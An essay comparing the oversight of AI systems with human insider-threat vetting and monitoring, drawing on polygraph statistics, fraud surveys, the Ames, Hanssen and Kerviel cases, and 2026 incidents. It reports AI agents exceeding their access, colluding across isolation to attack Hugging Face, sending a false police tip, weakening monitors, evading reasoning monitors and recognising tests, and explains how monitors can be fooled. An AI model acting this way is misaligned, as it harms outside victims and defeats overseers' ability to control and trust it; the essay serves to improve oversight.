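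In reality, spies may be rarer than 1 in 1,000 employees. The National Research Council counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, presumably Robert Hanssen. At that rate, only about 1 in 20,000 of those who failed the stricter test would be a spy, although undiscovered spies would make the true figure higher. Even at 1 in 1,000, for half of those who fail to be spies, a test that catches 8 of the 10 spies in the example could wrongly fail only about 1 loyal employee in 1,250, whereas the example's test wrongly fails about 1 in 6.

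Doctors face a similar problem when they screen for a rare disease. They usually follow a positive result with a more accurate test, but there is no such test for spying. The committee therefore advised agencies screening with polygraphs to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead them to relax other security measures. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories had prompted the review, later reduced its testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* reports a drop from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500.

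False alarms can harm innocent employees and take investigators' time away from real threats. The CIA employee with the inheritance had also struggled with routine polygraphs. Although the money had an innocent explanation, the CIA took away the employee's access to sensitive operations. The case lasted a year and took up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to find the person betraying the agency's Soviet sources, who turned out to be Ames.

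### How much each sign should change the overseer's mind

Dividing s by f gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a warning sign points to guilt. A ratio of 5 means that guilty people show the sign five times as often as innocent people, while a ratio of 1 means that the sign is worthless. Arrest records have a ratio close to 1. According to a Verizon list of warning signs reprinted in Dark Reading's *Data Security*, more than 30% of insiders who sabotaged IT systems had been arrested before. But about 30% of all American adults have been arrested by age 23.

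| Warning sign | Share of guilty who show it | Share of innocent who show it | Likelihood ratio | A prior chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails polygraph, lenient setting | 20% | 0.4% | 51 | about 1 in 20 |
| Fails polygraph, strict setting | 80% | 16% | 5 | about 1 in 200 |
| Untrained judge thinks they are lying | 47% | 39% | 1.2 | about 1 in 830 |
| Has an arrest record | just over 30% | about 30% | about 1 | about 1 in 1,000 |

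The table is only a rough comparison because the polygraph figures are hypothetical and generous, and the untrained judges in the experiments were telling lies from truths rather than spies from loyal staff.

A capability gap makes the ratios worse. Suppose the spies in the example learned to control their responses so well that they failed the strict test no more often than anyone else. Then s, the share of spies who fail, would drop from 80% to 16%, or fewer than two of the ten on average. The agency would still have nearly 1,600 loyal employees to investigate, and a pass would no longer be evidence of loyalty. According to the National Research Council, people can deliberately alter every response that the polygraph measures, and doing so seems to beat the test in some laboratory conditions. The test may work worst on the people the agency most wants to catch. The committee was particularly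 concerned about major threats with the resources and incentive to prepare, though it didn't know whether their efforts would fool an examiner trained to look for them.

### Ames and Montes

Ames passed a polygraph when he joined the CIA in 1962, and a background investigation found nothing against him in police or credit records. Those results may well have been right, since he did not start spying until April 1985. He took another test in May 1986. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the examiner noticed a reaction when he asked whether a foreign service had ever tried to recruit Ames. Ames offered innocent explanations, the examiner repeated the questions, and Ames passed. FBI specialists who read the charts in 1993 concluded that the CIA had never resolved this sign of deception, and they also saw deceptive responses about disclosing classified material. If the FBI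 was right, the polygraph had recorded useful evidence and the examiner had let Ames explain part of it away. The Los Angeles Times reports that he passed another test in 1991.

Ana Montes is a better example of what vetting at entry should catch. Cuban intelligence recruited her in late 1984, when she was a paralegal at the Justice Department, and she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) the next year. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the Actions Taken to Deter Detect and Investigate* (2005) states in a section heading that she "beats the polygraph", but censors removed most of the account from the public version. The DIA kept polygraph charts for only 90 days, so specialists could not easily have re-examined hers as they did Ames's. The report recommended keeping charts for at least 35 years.

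The DIA also reinvestigated Montes while she worked there. In 1991 she admitted that she had given false information about her past when she applied. A reviewer noted that she seemed to twist the truth to suit her needs, but the lie was six years old, and five colleagues and supervisors had spoken well of her. The agency renewed her access. In 1992 she used privacy law to request her own security file, photographed the investigative reports and gave them to the Cubans. Another reinvestigation, in 1996 and 1997, raised no concerns, and the FBI did not arrest her until September 2001.

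Neither Montes nor Ames needed to be much more capable than their vetters to pass. Montes was one of the government's leading experts on Cuba, but Ames ranked in the bottom sixth of CIA operations officers at his grade in his last years there. If someone as mediocre as Ames could pass, a much more capable insider would probably have little difficulty.

The National Research Council thought that polygraphs probably do have some value in deterring people and drawing out admissions. Ames later said that he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a test the following year. In 1983 the CIA dismissed another officer, Edward Lee Howard, after he made damaging admissions during a polygraph. The admissions came too late, because he already knew about CIA operations in Moscow and, angry at his dismissal, betrayed several of them to the KGB. Deterrence and admissions also depend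 on people believing that the test works, so a subject who knows how weak the evidence for it is has less reason to worry.

Even perfect vetting at entry would miss people who turn later, as Ames did. If Martin and Mercer are right, most known insiders fall into this group. The proportion among all insiders could be different, since those who join with a plan and a foreign service's help may be less likely to get caught. Montes, who was recruited before she joined, spied for about sixteen years and Ames for nine, but two cases are far too few to settle the question.

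### Evaluating an AI system before deployment

Developers vet AI systems mainly through evaluations, in which they give a model tasks and questions before deployment and study how it behaves. Martin and Mercer list four things to look for in anyone who wants to be trusted: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three apply reasonably well to AI systems, and some evaluations already test whether models lie or cheat. Intentions are harder to define and test in a model, yet bad intentions are the main reason to worry about a capable insider.

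A person's vetting file contains a lot that other people wrote, such as court records and references, whereas the most important evidence about a model is usually its own behaviour. The developer also has records of the training data and methods, which are valuable because the model can't change them by performing well in a test. However, researchers can't yet reliably infer a model's character from these records. The records may also become less independent of the systems they describe as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

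An untrustworthy model may lose very little by behaving well in a test, because it may have nothing to gain from misbehaving in an artificial scenario. It only needs to recognise such scenarios, and GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of doing so than GPT-6 Astra did. A trustworthy model may recognise tests just as readily and behave well anyway. Both models would get the same score, so the overseer could not use it to tell them apart.

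In other respects, AI systems are much easier to vet than people. Martin and Mercer note that language models are endlessly patient and that developers can run many automated tests quickly. Shlegeris writes in *Control & Computer Security* that a single AI system does so much work that it resembles "an employee who lives for a million years". An employer could reasonably spend a thousand person-years testing such an employee. Kelly notes that a model, unlike an employee, has no constitutional rights that limit what testers may do.

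The low base rate that undermines the polygraph is also less of an obstacle when vetting models. A developer has only a few models to test at a time, and can investigate every failure in depth instead of choosing among 1,606 suspects. A false alarm might delay a product, but it doesn't ruin a loyal employee's career. But nobody knows the base rate of untrustworthy models. It could be much higher than 1 in 1,000, which would make a pass less reassuring.

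Testers can also restore a model to the same saved state before each test, so unlike a job candidate, it doesn't remember the previous interview. They can repeat a scenario a thousand times, changing one detail at a time, to find out what triggers a bad action. This may also help them tell whether the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Worse behavior in more realistic scenarios would be important evidence of this, even if the model does well on average.

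Suppose a model misbehaves at random in 1 of every 1,000 situations. The chance of seeing this at least once is 63% in 1,000 tests and more than 99% in 5,000. No employer could watch a candidate in 5,000 situations before hiring them. Now suppose the model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well in those. Only about 50 of the 5,000 tests are then informative, and the chance of seeing it misbehave falls to about 5%. If it recognised every test, the chance would be zero however many tests the developer ran. These numbers are invented, but they show that repetition reduces the risk of missing misbehaviour by chance and does little about an error that recurs in every test. The CIA had the same problem when it tested Ames again in 1991.

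### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Evaluations do find serious faults, even though models can recognise some of them. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October because of what its testers saw. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relayed that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting is supposed to make such decisions possible.

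It is less clear how far this success would extend to a model that was trying to pass. OpenAI's testers saw the fault because GPT-6.1 Astra displayed it. OpenAI might have released a model that had the same tendency but was better at recognizing tests.

The decision also shows how quickly a vetting result can go out of date. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's own test of staying within scope, yet its successor had trouble doing so. The tests may have differed, but a good record for one version doesn't guarantee good behaviour from the next. Martin and Mercer warn that organisations may examine an upgrade less carefully than the original system. They also describe how a system could become a threat after deployment without any upgrade, for instance if well-meaning staff gradually change its instructions or an outsider interferes with it. The CIA could not have kept Ames as he was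 in 1962, but developers can keep a model's trained parameters fixed and check that nobody has altered them.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, but it had to run the model in-house to discover the problem. A developer worried about insiders in its own organisation needs to vet a model before staff start using it for real work, which may be months before a public release.

When a model fails a test, its developer will want to retrain it until it passes. Retraining could remove the fault or merely teach the model to hide it. An employer who coached a dishonest applicant through repeated interviews would run a similar risk. Martin and Mercer describe experiments in which researchers trained models to be covertly malicious, in some cases from a certain date onwards. Further training intended to make the models behave well did not completely remove the deception.

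### Looking inside the model

Besides observing a model's behaviour, a developer can record its internal calculations as it works, and researchers can interpret some of them. Martin and Mercer mention mathematical probes that locate where a model represents certain things. In principle, such a probe might show that a model regards a statement as false while asserting it, or that it has recognised a test. The model's good behaviour would then matter less, because the evidence would come from internal calculations it may not control.

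Inspecting a model's internals resembles giving a person a polygraph test, which was also meant to avoid relying on what people say, but model inspectors have several advantages. A polygraph measures a few bodily responses that anxiety can produce as easily as lying, while a developer can record everything a model computes. Researchers can also build a model with a known hidden fault and check whether a probe finds it. They can repeat this thousands of times knowing the right answer, whereas researchers in polygraph field studies can't be sure who was lying.

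But the National Research Council found weaknesses in polygraph screening that model probes could share. Results from mock crimes did not justify confidence in staff screening, and a probe that detects faults planted by researchers may likewise miss deception that arose in some other way. The committee also said that polygraph researchers had never developed and tested a theory of what produces the responses. If inspectors find a pattern that accompanies lying in their experiments but don't know why, it might disappear in a new model or turn out to reflect something else.

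As the capability gap grows, a developer will still be able to restore models and test them thousands of times, since neither requires the testers to be cleverer than the model. These methods should keep finding faults that a model makes no effort to hide. They will become less useful against a model that does hide its faults if more capable models continue to get better at recognising tests. The testers would then need scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real work, and these seem likely to get harder to design as the model's judgement improves.

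Internal inspection could become more or less reliable as models grow more capable. Overseers will still be able to record a model's calculations without its cooperation, but more capable models may represent things in ways that people find harder to interpret. Training that rewards a model for satisfying a probe could also teach it to satisfy the probe without becoming more honest. Better tools, including AI systems that the overseer has good reason to trust, could make inspection more reliable. To measure the net effect, developers could plant faults in models of increasing ability and record how often inspectors find them without being told which models to suspect. A falling detection rate would be a clear warning, but a steady rate wouldn't show whether inspectors could find a fault that nobody had planted.

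## Monitoring: noticing misconduct after access is given

Organisations rely on monitoring to catch employees who turn against them after passing vetting. Software now does much of this work. It records what people do on their computers, scores how suspicious it looks and alerts an analyst when the score passes a set level. In *Control & Computer Security*, Kelly describes the US government's insider-threat staff as a small, "boutique" team with access to every data source. He would keep this team somewhat separate from the security division, just as companies keep auditors separate from the managers they audit.

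### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Innocent people sometimes behave oddly, and guilty people behave normally most of the time. Kelly says most minor security violations come from staff trying to get their work done. As with a polygraph, a stricter monitoring setting reduces misses (misconduct that raises no alarm) but produces more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which engineers first worked out for radar, describes this trade-off.

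Suppose software gives every employee a suspicion score for each day at work. The scores for normal days form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores for days with misconduct form a curve of the same shape, but with a higher average, d. The software raises an alarm whenever a score exceeds a threshold, t. Then

share of malicious days that raise an alarm = Φ(d − t)

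share of normal days that raise an alarm = Φ(−t)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Raising t reduces both shares, so the overseer can only have fewer false alarms by accepting more misses. A larger d improves the choice itself, because the two curves overlap less.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each work 20 days a month, for a total of 100,000 "user-days", and 100 of these (0.1%) involve misconduct. If d is 3 and the company sets t at 2.33, a score that only 1% of normal days exceed, the software catches 75 of the 100 malicious days and raises 999 false alarms. Only about 7% of the alarms are genuine, again because misconduct is so rare. If each alarm takes half an hour to check, the company needs three or four full-time analysts to check them all, which it can afford.

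Now suppose that the insider is better at making misconduct look like ordinary work, which moves the two curves closer together:

| Distance between the averages (d) | Malicious days caught, out of 100, with about 1,000 false alarms | False alarms if the company insists on catching 75 | Analysts needed to check the alarms in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75 | about 1,000 | 3 to 4 |
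| 2 | 37 | about 9,200 | 29 |
| 1 | 9 | about 37,200 | 116 |
| 0 | 1 | about 74,900 | 234 |

With a fixed number of analysts, the company goes from catching three-quarters of malicious days to catching hardly any. To keep catching three-quarters when d is 1, it would need one analyst for every 43 employees. When d is 0, the alarms are no better than picking user-days at random. In this example, the insider only has to know what normal work looks like and be able to imitate it, and doesn't have to touch the monitoring software.

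Even a capable insider can't make every action look like normal work. An engineer who never works on payroll, however clever, can't make opening the payroll database look routine. Narrow access therefore helps monitoring as well as directly preventing harm, because it leaves fewer actions that could pass as part of the job.

The overseer can also combine evidence over time. Suppose an insider's daily scores average half a standard deviation above normal, which is too little to notice on any one day. Over n days, the insider's total exceeds the normal total by an average of 0.5 × n daily standard deviations, while random variation in the total grows only with √n. The insider's total is therefore, on average, 0.5 × √n of its own standard deviations above normal, which reaches 3 after 36 working days. This assumes that each day's random variation is independent of the next day's, which isn't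 quite true because people have busy months and change projects. But it shows why old records are valuable against a cautious insider.

### A test on real corporate data

*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of monitoring software under fairly realistic conditions. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had collected records from a company with about 5,500 computer users, each performing about 1,000 recorded actions a day. A separate team of experts inserted invented misconduct, based on case studies of known insiders, into the records of real employees. It appeared in about 0.08% of user-days, close to the 0.1% in the example above. The researchers were told which records contained it only after they had produced their results.

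The researchers ran 484 experiments on two months of data, using a variety of detectors. One general detector learned which combinations of measurements were normal by comparing the real records with artificial ones in which each measurement varied independently. It gave high scores to days with unusual combinations. Another detector looked for ambitious leaders who recruit colleagues to steal the company's intellectual property and start a rival firm.

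| Detector | Malicious user-days in the month | Accuracy index | Found in top 50 | Top 500 | Top 1,000 | Top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, October | 44 | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 37 |
| Ambitious leader, September | 98 | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 46 | 48 |

The accuracy index is the one used for the polygraph, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, the index would equal Φ(d / √2), and 0.979 would mean that d was about 2.9. The general detector would then have found about 30 of the 44 malicious user-days among its 1,000 highest scores, but it found only 11. This is probably because real employees do strange but innocent things more often than a bell curve predicts, so innocent user-days take up more of the highest scores. A detector can therefore have a high accuracy index and still find little misconduct for the time analysts spend.

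The ambitious-leader detector had a much lower index but was more useful to an analyst with time for 500 cases. It put 43 of the 98 malicious user-days in the top 500 but only five more in the next 4,500, and it excluded 33 altogether because they did not fit its assumptions. A detector built for one form of misconduct gives an overseer far more useful alarms if the insider acts that way, but is of very little use if the insider does something else. A more capable insider presumably has more alternatives, including some that nobody has thought to write a detector for.

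There is some evidence that software can detect unexpected kinds of misconduct. *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*, by Young, Memory and colleagues, reports that a later version of the system detected, in eight months of data, a large variety of invented cases that its developers had not anticipated. In the 2013 tests, for every scenario planted in October, at least one detector ranked a participant in the top 0.5% of users. Investigators could have started with that person and traced their contacts.

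Senator and colleagues also found that signs which look useless individually can matter in combination. When they removed the 29 measurements that varied least, out of 83, the general detector's accuracy index for September fell from 0.970 to 0.793. They concluded that analysts who concentrate on a few obvious signs would probably miss insiders. Using many measurements also makes evasion harder, because the insider has to make dozens of them look normal at once. Senator and colleagues suggest that people will also find it harder to disguise their behaviour if the software examines it over several periods.

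However, the planted cases were based on known insiders, most of whom had presumably been caught, so the results are best read as evidence about people of ordinary ability. The researchers said their system wasn't yet ready for use.

### How organisations discover fraud

Outside such experiments, software detects only a small share of the misconduct that is discovered. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members every two years about frauds that employees have committed against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15%, and management review 13%. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed about 3%, and surveillance about 2%. More than half of the tips came from employees, and about a third came from outsiders such as customers and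 suppliers.

When monitoring found a fraud, it usually did so sooner than a tip or the police. The median fraud had lasted 6 months when surveillance found it, 7 months when automated monitoring did, 12 months when a tip did, and 24 months when the police informed the employer. This doesn't prove that more software would shorten the other frauds, since software may mainly catch the kinds that are easy to catch early.

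Relying on tips could be a problem for organisations that employ AI systems. Someone can only give a tip if they notice that something is wrong and understand roughly what it means. According to ACFE, 84% of fraudsters showed at least one behavioural warning sign. An AI system doesn't show signs such as buying a car it can't afford or becoming defensive when a colleague asks to see the accounts. People outside the organisation could still report damage that an AI system did to them, but only after it happened.

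The survey also shows how long frauds last at different ranks:

| Position | Share of cases | Median duration | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 41% | 8 months | $50,000 |
| Manager | 41% | 14 months | $125,000 |
| Owner or executive | 16% | 23 months | $475,000 |

This is weak evidence about the capability gap, because rank is a poor measure of ability. Executives have wider access than clerks, and they often have authority over the people who might report them. They may also commit different types of fraud. Schemes to falsify financial statements, which featured in 20% of the cases from upper management, typically lasted 24 months whoever was responsible. The figures support a narrower claim, that frauds last longer when the fraudster has power over the overseer. An AI system that manages other systems, or helps to run the monitoring, could have similar power.

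These durations all come from frauds that somebody eventually discovered. The cleverest fraudsters may not appear in the survey, so it can't show how much longer their frauds last.

### Robert Hanssen

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003) records that he spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, 1985 to 1991 and 1999 to 2001. He was active for about nine of those 21 years. He betrayed dozens of American sources, at least three of whom were later executed.

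From 1995 Hanssen worked unsupervised at the State Department, on a computer connected to the FBI's case files. He made thousands of searches for sensitive information he did not need for his job. He also repeatedly searched for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to check whether the FBI suspected him. In the spring of 1999 he came across documents about the FBI's hunt for a Russian spy. The spy was Hanssen, but the FBI was investigating an innocent CIA officer, whose name Hanssen learned within a day. FBI staff had not meant to put such documents on the system, but many had ended up there through mistakes and poor training.

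The system kept a log of searches, but the FBI did not review it unless someone had already made an allegation. When agents examined Hanssen's searches, they found that he had entered his own surname as early as July 1997, more than three years before his arrest. The FBI could have discovered this by reading the log, without better software. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought that Hanssen would have struggled to explain the search innocently, and that an audit would have flagged him for investigation.

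The FBI did notice some of Hanssen's other misconduct. Its computer specialists discovered that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his work computer, and they reported him. Hanssen told the security manager he needed it to connect a colour printer, and he faced no consequences. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor about unexplained cash in Hanssen's house, but the supervisor dismissed the matter.

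These incidents show that an alarm is useful only if the person who receives it judges it correctly. If software flags 75% of malicious days, but the insider persuades the analyst to dismiss two-thirds of those alarms, the organisation catches only 25% of those days. A subject with a large advantage in persuasion or technical knowledge could therefore defeat monitoring at this stage, even if the software flagged its conduct.

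The FBI identified Hanssen through information from Russia, not through its own monitoring. According to Time's *The FBI Spy*, an informer supplied a piece of a plastic bag with two of his fingerprints on it. Two analysts who had worked with him also recognised his voice on a recording of a 1986 telephone call. A Russian source then produced the KGB's file on him. A guest interviewed in LAist's *Robert Hanssen a Brief History* says that the FBI paid $7 million for the file and that it contained the bag and the recording. The accounts differ on the order of events, but in both, Hanssen was exposed by something like a tip, which is how 43% of frauds come to light.

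The DOJ Office of the Inspector General described Hanssen as a mediocre agent with strong technical abilities, not a "master spy". He used his knowledge of the FBI's methods, but he was also reckless. He once proposed his best friend to the Russians as a recruit, and he deposited their cash in a savings account under his own name, a block from FBI headquarters. His long career is therefore weak evidence that a capable insider can outwit a good monitor, and much stronger evidence that an organisation can leave a working monitor unused for years.

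### AI agents in 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases in which AI agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. This count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga. By his own tally, the number is probably over 80. About half of the incidents affected someone outside the company, including the US State Department, whose online forms some agents reached.

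The best-known incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a large group of agents whose hacking skills OpenAI had been testing probably attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack.

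Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during the company's own tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model also published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed and ran. The table lists these incidents with three others.

| Incident | Date of act | Date noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
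| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI's agents breach Australia's Medicare portal | June | Unclear; OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach | Unclear; the notice came from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations in tests | From April | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Unclear; the disclosure came from Anthropic |
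| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unclear; Google confirmed the breaches about four months later | Unclear; the confirmation came from Google |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to police in Philadelphia | 18 July | About 28 September, 72 days later | Unclear; the 72-day figure comes from Anthropic |

Only the first and last rows give a reasonable idea of how long misconduct went unnoticed. In the other three, the developer may have known for some time before it notified anyone or disclosed or confirmed anything.

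Anthropic's test breaches are a clear case of misconfiguration. TechRadar reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. A model that treats its environment as a simulation has little reason to hide an attack. Anyone checking whether the machines were contacting real computers could probably have seen the problem.

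The agents in the Hugging Face attack outmatched the barriers that should have kept them isolated, but it is less clear that they outmatched a monitor. Isolated agents should exchange no messages, so 70,000 messages would be a very strong signal to anyone looking for them. Yet Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, which suggests that OpenAI's monitoring either didn't cover the right activity or was too slow.

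Among the cases with a known delay, the false police tip went unnoticed the longest. Probably nobody read the message, or somebody read it and assumed it was part of a simulation. Deception by the AI system is less likely, because a message to a police force is so unlike normal test behaviour that a reader would probably have noticed it. The Australian and Google incidents could also have gone unread or been mistaken for part of a simulation.

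None of the five incidents clearly shows an agent outwitting an attentive, well-placed monitor. But the table would not include an agent that completely deceived its monitor, just as ACFE's survey doesn't include the most successful fraudsters. TechRadar says that agents have weakened their own monitors, although it doesn't describe a case. If that is true, some agents can already defeat a monitor they can access.

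Detectors based on human cases may also lead overseers to look for the wrong motives in AI insiders. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers. That motive fits none of the profiles for which Senator and colleagues had built detectors: saboteurs, thieves, fraudsters, careless users and angry employees.

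### Official advice on incidents

In mid-October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, on incidents involving "super intelligence", their term for highly capable AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but says it may also apply to those that deploy them. TechRadar calls it the first joint government attempt to apply established incident-response methods to such incidents.

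The document names four places to monitor an agent: the model itself, the harness (the software that runs the model and carries out its commands), the host computer and the network. It also says that after an incident, developers should revoke any of the agent's credentials they control and notify affected outsiders.

TechRadar objects that the list leaves out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent uses other systems. When an agent logs in to a cloud service, the service makes its own record of what the account did, which the agent can't change if the service keeps it properly. The article recommends checking an agent's report of its own actions against such records. Its author sells security services, so he has an interest in finding gaps, but the advice is sensible. The service can record an agent's actions even if the overseer is less clever than the agent. The FBI's log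 recorded Hanssen's searches whether or not he was more technically skilled than the security staff.

An organisation also has to keep its logs until someone needs them. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. An organisation that kept logs for that long and learned of a breach after 84 days would have six days to save its record of the breach. After four months, the record would be gone. Longer retention is cheap compared with hiring analysts, and it also lets the security team combine weak signals over many weeks.

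What counts as an incident is also disputed. According to TechRadar, the official definition excludes actions that an outsider causes by planting instructions in material the agent reads, or by tampering with the model beforehand. The definition treats the agent in these cases as having followed instructions. This distinction may help a developer who wants to know why a model misbehaved. It matters less for monitoring, because the overseer sees an account doing something harmful and has to stop it before knowing the cause.

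The article's most useful suggestion for measuring a monitor is to replay the recorded actions from an incident through the organisation's detectors before turning the agent back on, and see whether they raise an alarm. This would reveal a monitor that was absent or covering the wrong activity. The test would be less informative about a more capable agent, which might reach the same result through different actions.

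### Overseers that read everything

The best reply to these worries is that AI systems can also be overseers, and they can read every action, which no human team can. In the company that Senator and colleagues studied, users performed about 5.5 million recorded actions a day. At one second per action, reading one day's records would take 191 people an eight-hour day. At a minute each, the messages and files the agents exchanged around the Hugging Face attack would take one person 29 weeks of full-time work to read. Software has long been able to count such actions, but AI overseers can also read a message and compare its content with the task the agent was given.

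AI oversight would probably have made a large difference in the known cases. An AI overseer reading Hanssen's search log would have found his own name and address there, and one reading the agents' outgoing messages would have seen the police tip. An AI overseer could also block a harmful action promptly, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, whereas a human analyst may not get to an alarm until days later.

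Reading everything helps less with the overlap between normal and malicious behaviour. In the example, the company needed 116 analysts to catch 75 malicious days when d was 1. It might need none if AI overseers did the checking, but they would have to separate the 75 real alarms from about 37,200 false ones. If they could see only what the original software saw, they would have no basis for telling them apart. Blocking every flagged user-day would stop more than a third of the company's legitimate work.

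AI overseers are valuable to the extent that they bring new evidence. If two monitors make unrelated errors, an overseer who combines their scores in the best way gets

d = √(d₁² + d₂²)

Suppose the original software has a d of 1 and an AI overseer that reads the content of each action has a d of 2.8. Their combined d is about 3, which returns the company to the top row of the table, with 75 malicious days caught and about 1,000 false alarms. If the AI overseer makes the same mistakes as the software, the formula no longer applies and the improvement could be close to zero.

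The main question is whether the second number stays high as the subject becomes more capable. A much less capable overseer may read an action without understanding its purpose, while an equally capable one may be a copy of the subject, and the two might collude. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning, at least in some tests, which suggests that written reasoning is already becoming less reliable as evidence.

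Normal behavior is harder to define for an AI agent than for an employee. Someone in the accounts department has years of similar working days to compare against, while an agent may do bookkeeping in the morning and repair software in the afternoon. A new version may also replace the agent overnight and behave differently. However, a company may have thousands of agents doing similar work, which gives it many more examples to compare. It can also give each agent a narrow job with its own account, so that anything outside the job stands out. These arrangements make misconduct easier to distinguish from normal work without requiring the overseer to be as intelligent as the agent.

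Monitoring works best against misconduct that involves an unusual action, such as opening the wrong file or contacting an unfamiliar computer. An agent could also do harm through its assigned work, for example by deliberately putting a flaw in software. Each action might be normal, and an overseer that read them all would still have to understand the software well enough to find the flaw.

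## Reviewing work the reviewer understands less well than its author

Even if every action an insider takes looks normal, the overseer can still inspect the resulting work. In most reviews, the reviewer knows about as much as the author. If the author knows much more, the reviewer can follow less of the work and has to take the rest on trust.

People often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. A shop owner may not understand how her accountant calculated the depreciation on her equipment, but she can compare the cash balance in the accounts with her bank statement. She doesn't need to know accounting to catch a false balance, and the accountant's skill won't help him hide one unless he can alter the bank's records.

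Reading the work and judging whether it is sound is expert review. The shop owner carried out an outside check, which compares the work with something that the author doesn't control. There are four main ways to do this:

| Outside check | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Independent record | Compares a claim with a record that someone else keeps | Which record to use |
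| Third party | Asks a person or firm named in the work whether the claim is true | Whom to ask |
| Observed outcome | Tests the work, or waits to see whether it does what the author promised | What result to expect, and when |
| Formal proof | Runs a program that checks every logical step | What the proved statement means |

According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available remedies work. An expertise gap makes the overseer less able to identify errors. Outside checks make errors easier to detect, so identifying them takes less expertise.

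An author's greater expertise in the work directly weakens expert review but not outside checks, though other skills can weaken those. An author who is good at hacking might alter the record that a check relies on, and a persuasive one might talk the reviewer out of asking for it. An organisation can reduce the risk of tampering by keeping the record where the author has no access to it, but it can't stop the author knowing more than the reviewer.

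### Jérôme Kerviel

In January 2008 Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised bets of €49 billion on share indexes. His desk's limit for market risk was €125 million. He had made his risk look small by entering fictitious trades that appeared to offset the bets. The bank closed its positions over three days and calculated that the fraud had cost it €4.9 billion overall.

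Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's internal inspectors, lists 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and could not link the other 10. In most cases, the control staff followed their procedures. They asked Kerviel or his assistant for an explanation and made sure the anomaly went away. The procedures did not require them to check whether the explanation was true, and they rarely did so on their own initiative.

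On 7 January 2008 the risk department's figures showed a very large exposure to one outside firm, because eight fictitious trades named that firm as the other party. The number was so high that staff suspected a mistake. An employee asked Kerviel about it, and he gave her a short answer in trading jargon, which she later admitted she had not understood. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January. The alert disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

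But the bank's accountants had received a copy of the trading data on 8 January, before Kerviel cancelled the trades, to calculate how much capital the bank had to hold. The eight trades therefore reappeared in their first results on 15 January. Several of the accountants couldn't understand his explanations either, but they kept asking and took the problem to their managers. On 17 January he told them that the trades were with a different firm, and the next day he produced a forged document to support this. A colleague then suggested phoning the firm on Saturday, 19 January, and this led to the discovery that the trade was fictitious.

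An independent record and a third party exposed a fraud that many requests for explanation had not. The requests may have helped Kerviel, who named the second firm at a meeting where he had just learned why the first one was causing trouble in the accounts. A well-informed subject can learn from each question what answer would satisfy the reviewer, but learns nothing from a call the reviewer makes to a third party without warning.

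Phoning the supposed other party to a fictitious trade could have exposed Kerviel earlier. In July 2007, one such trade took up $760 million of the bank's $1.23 billion risk limit for the firm it eventually phoned. Control staff noticed that the bank had exceeded the limit, but evidently nobody asked the firm about the trade. Kerviel's hidden position passed €30 billion that month.

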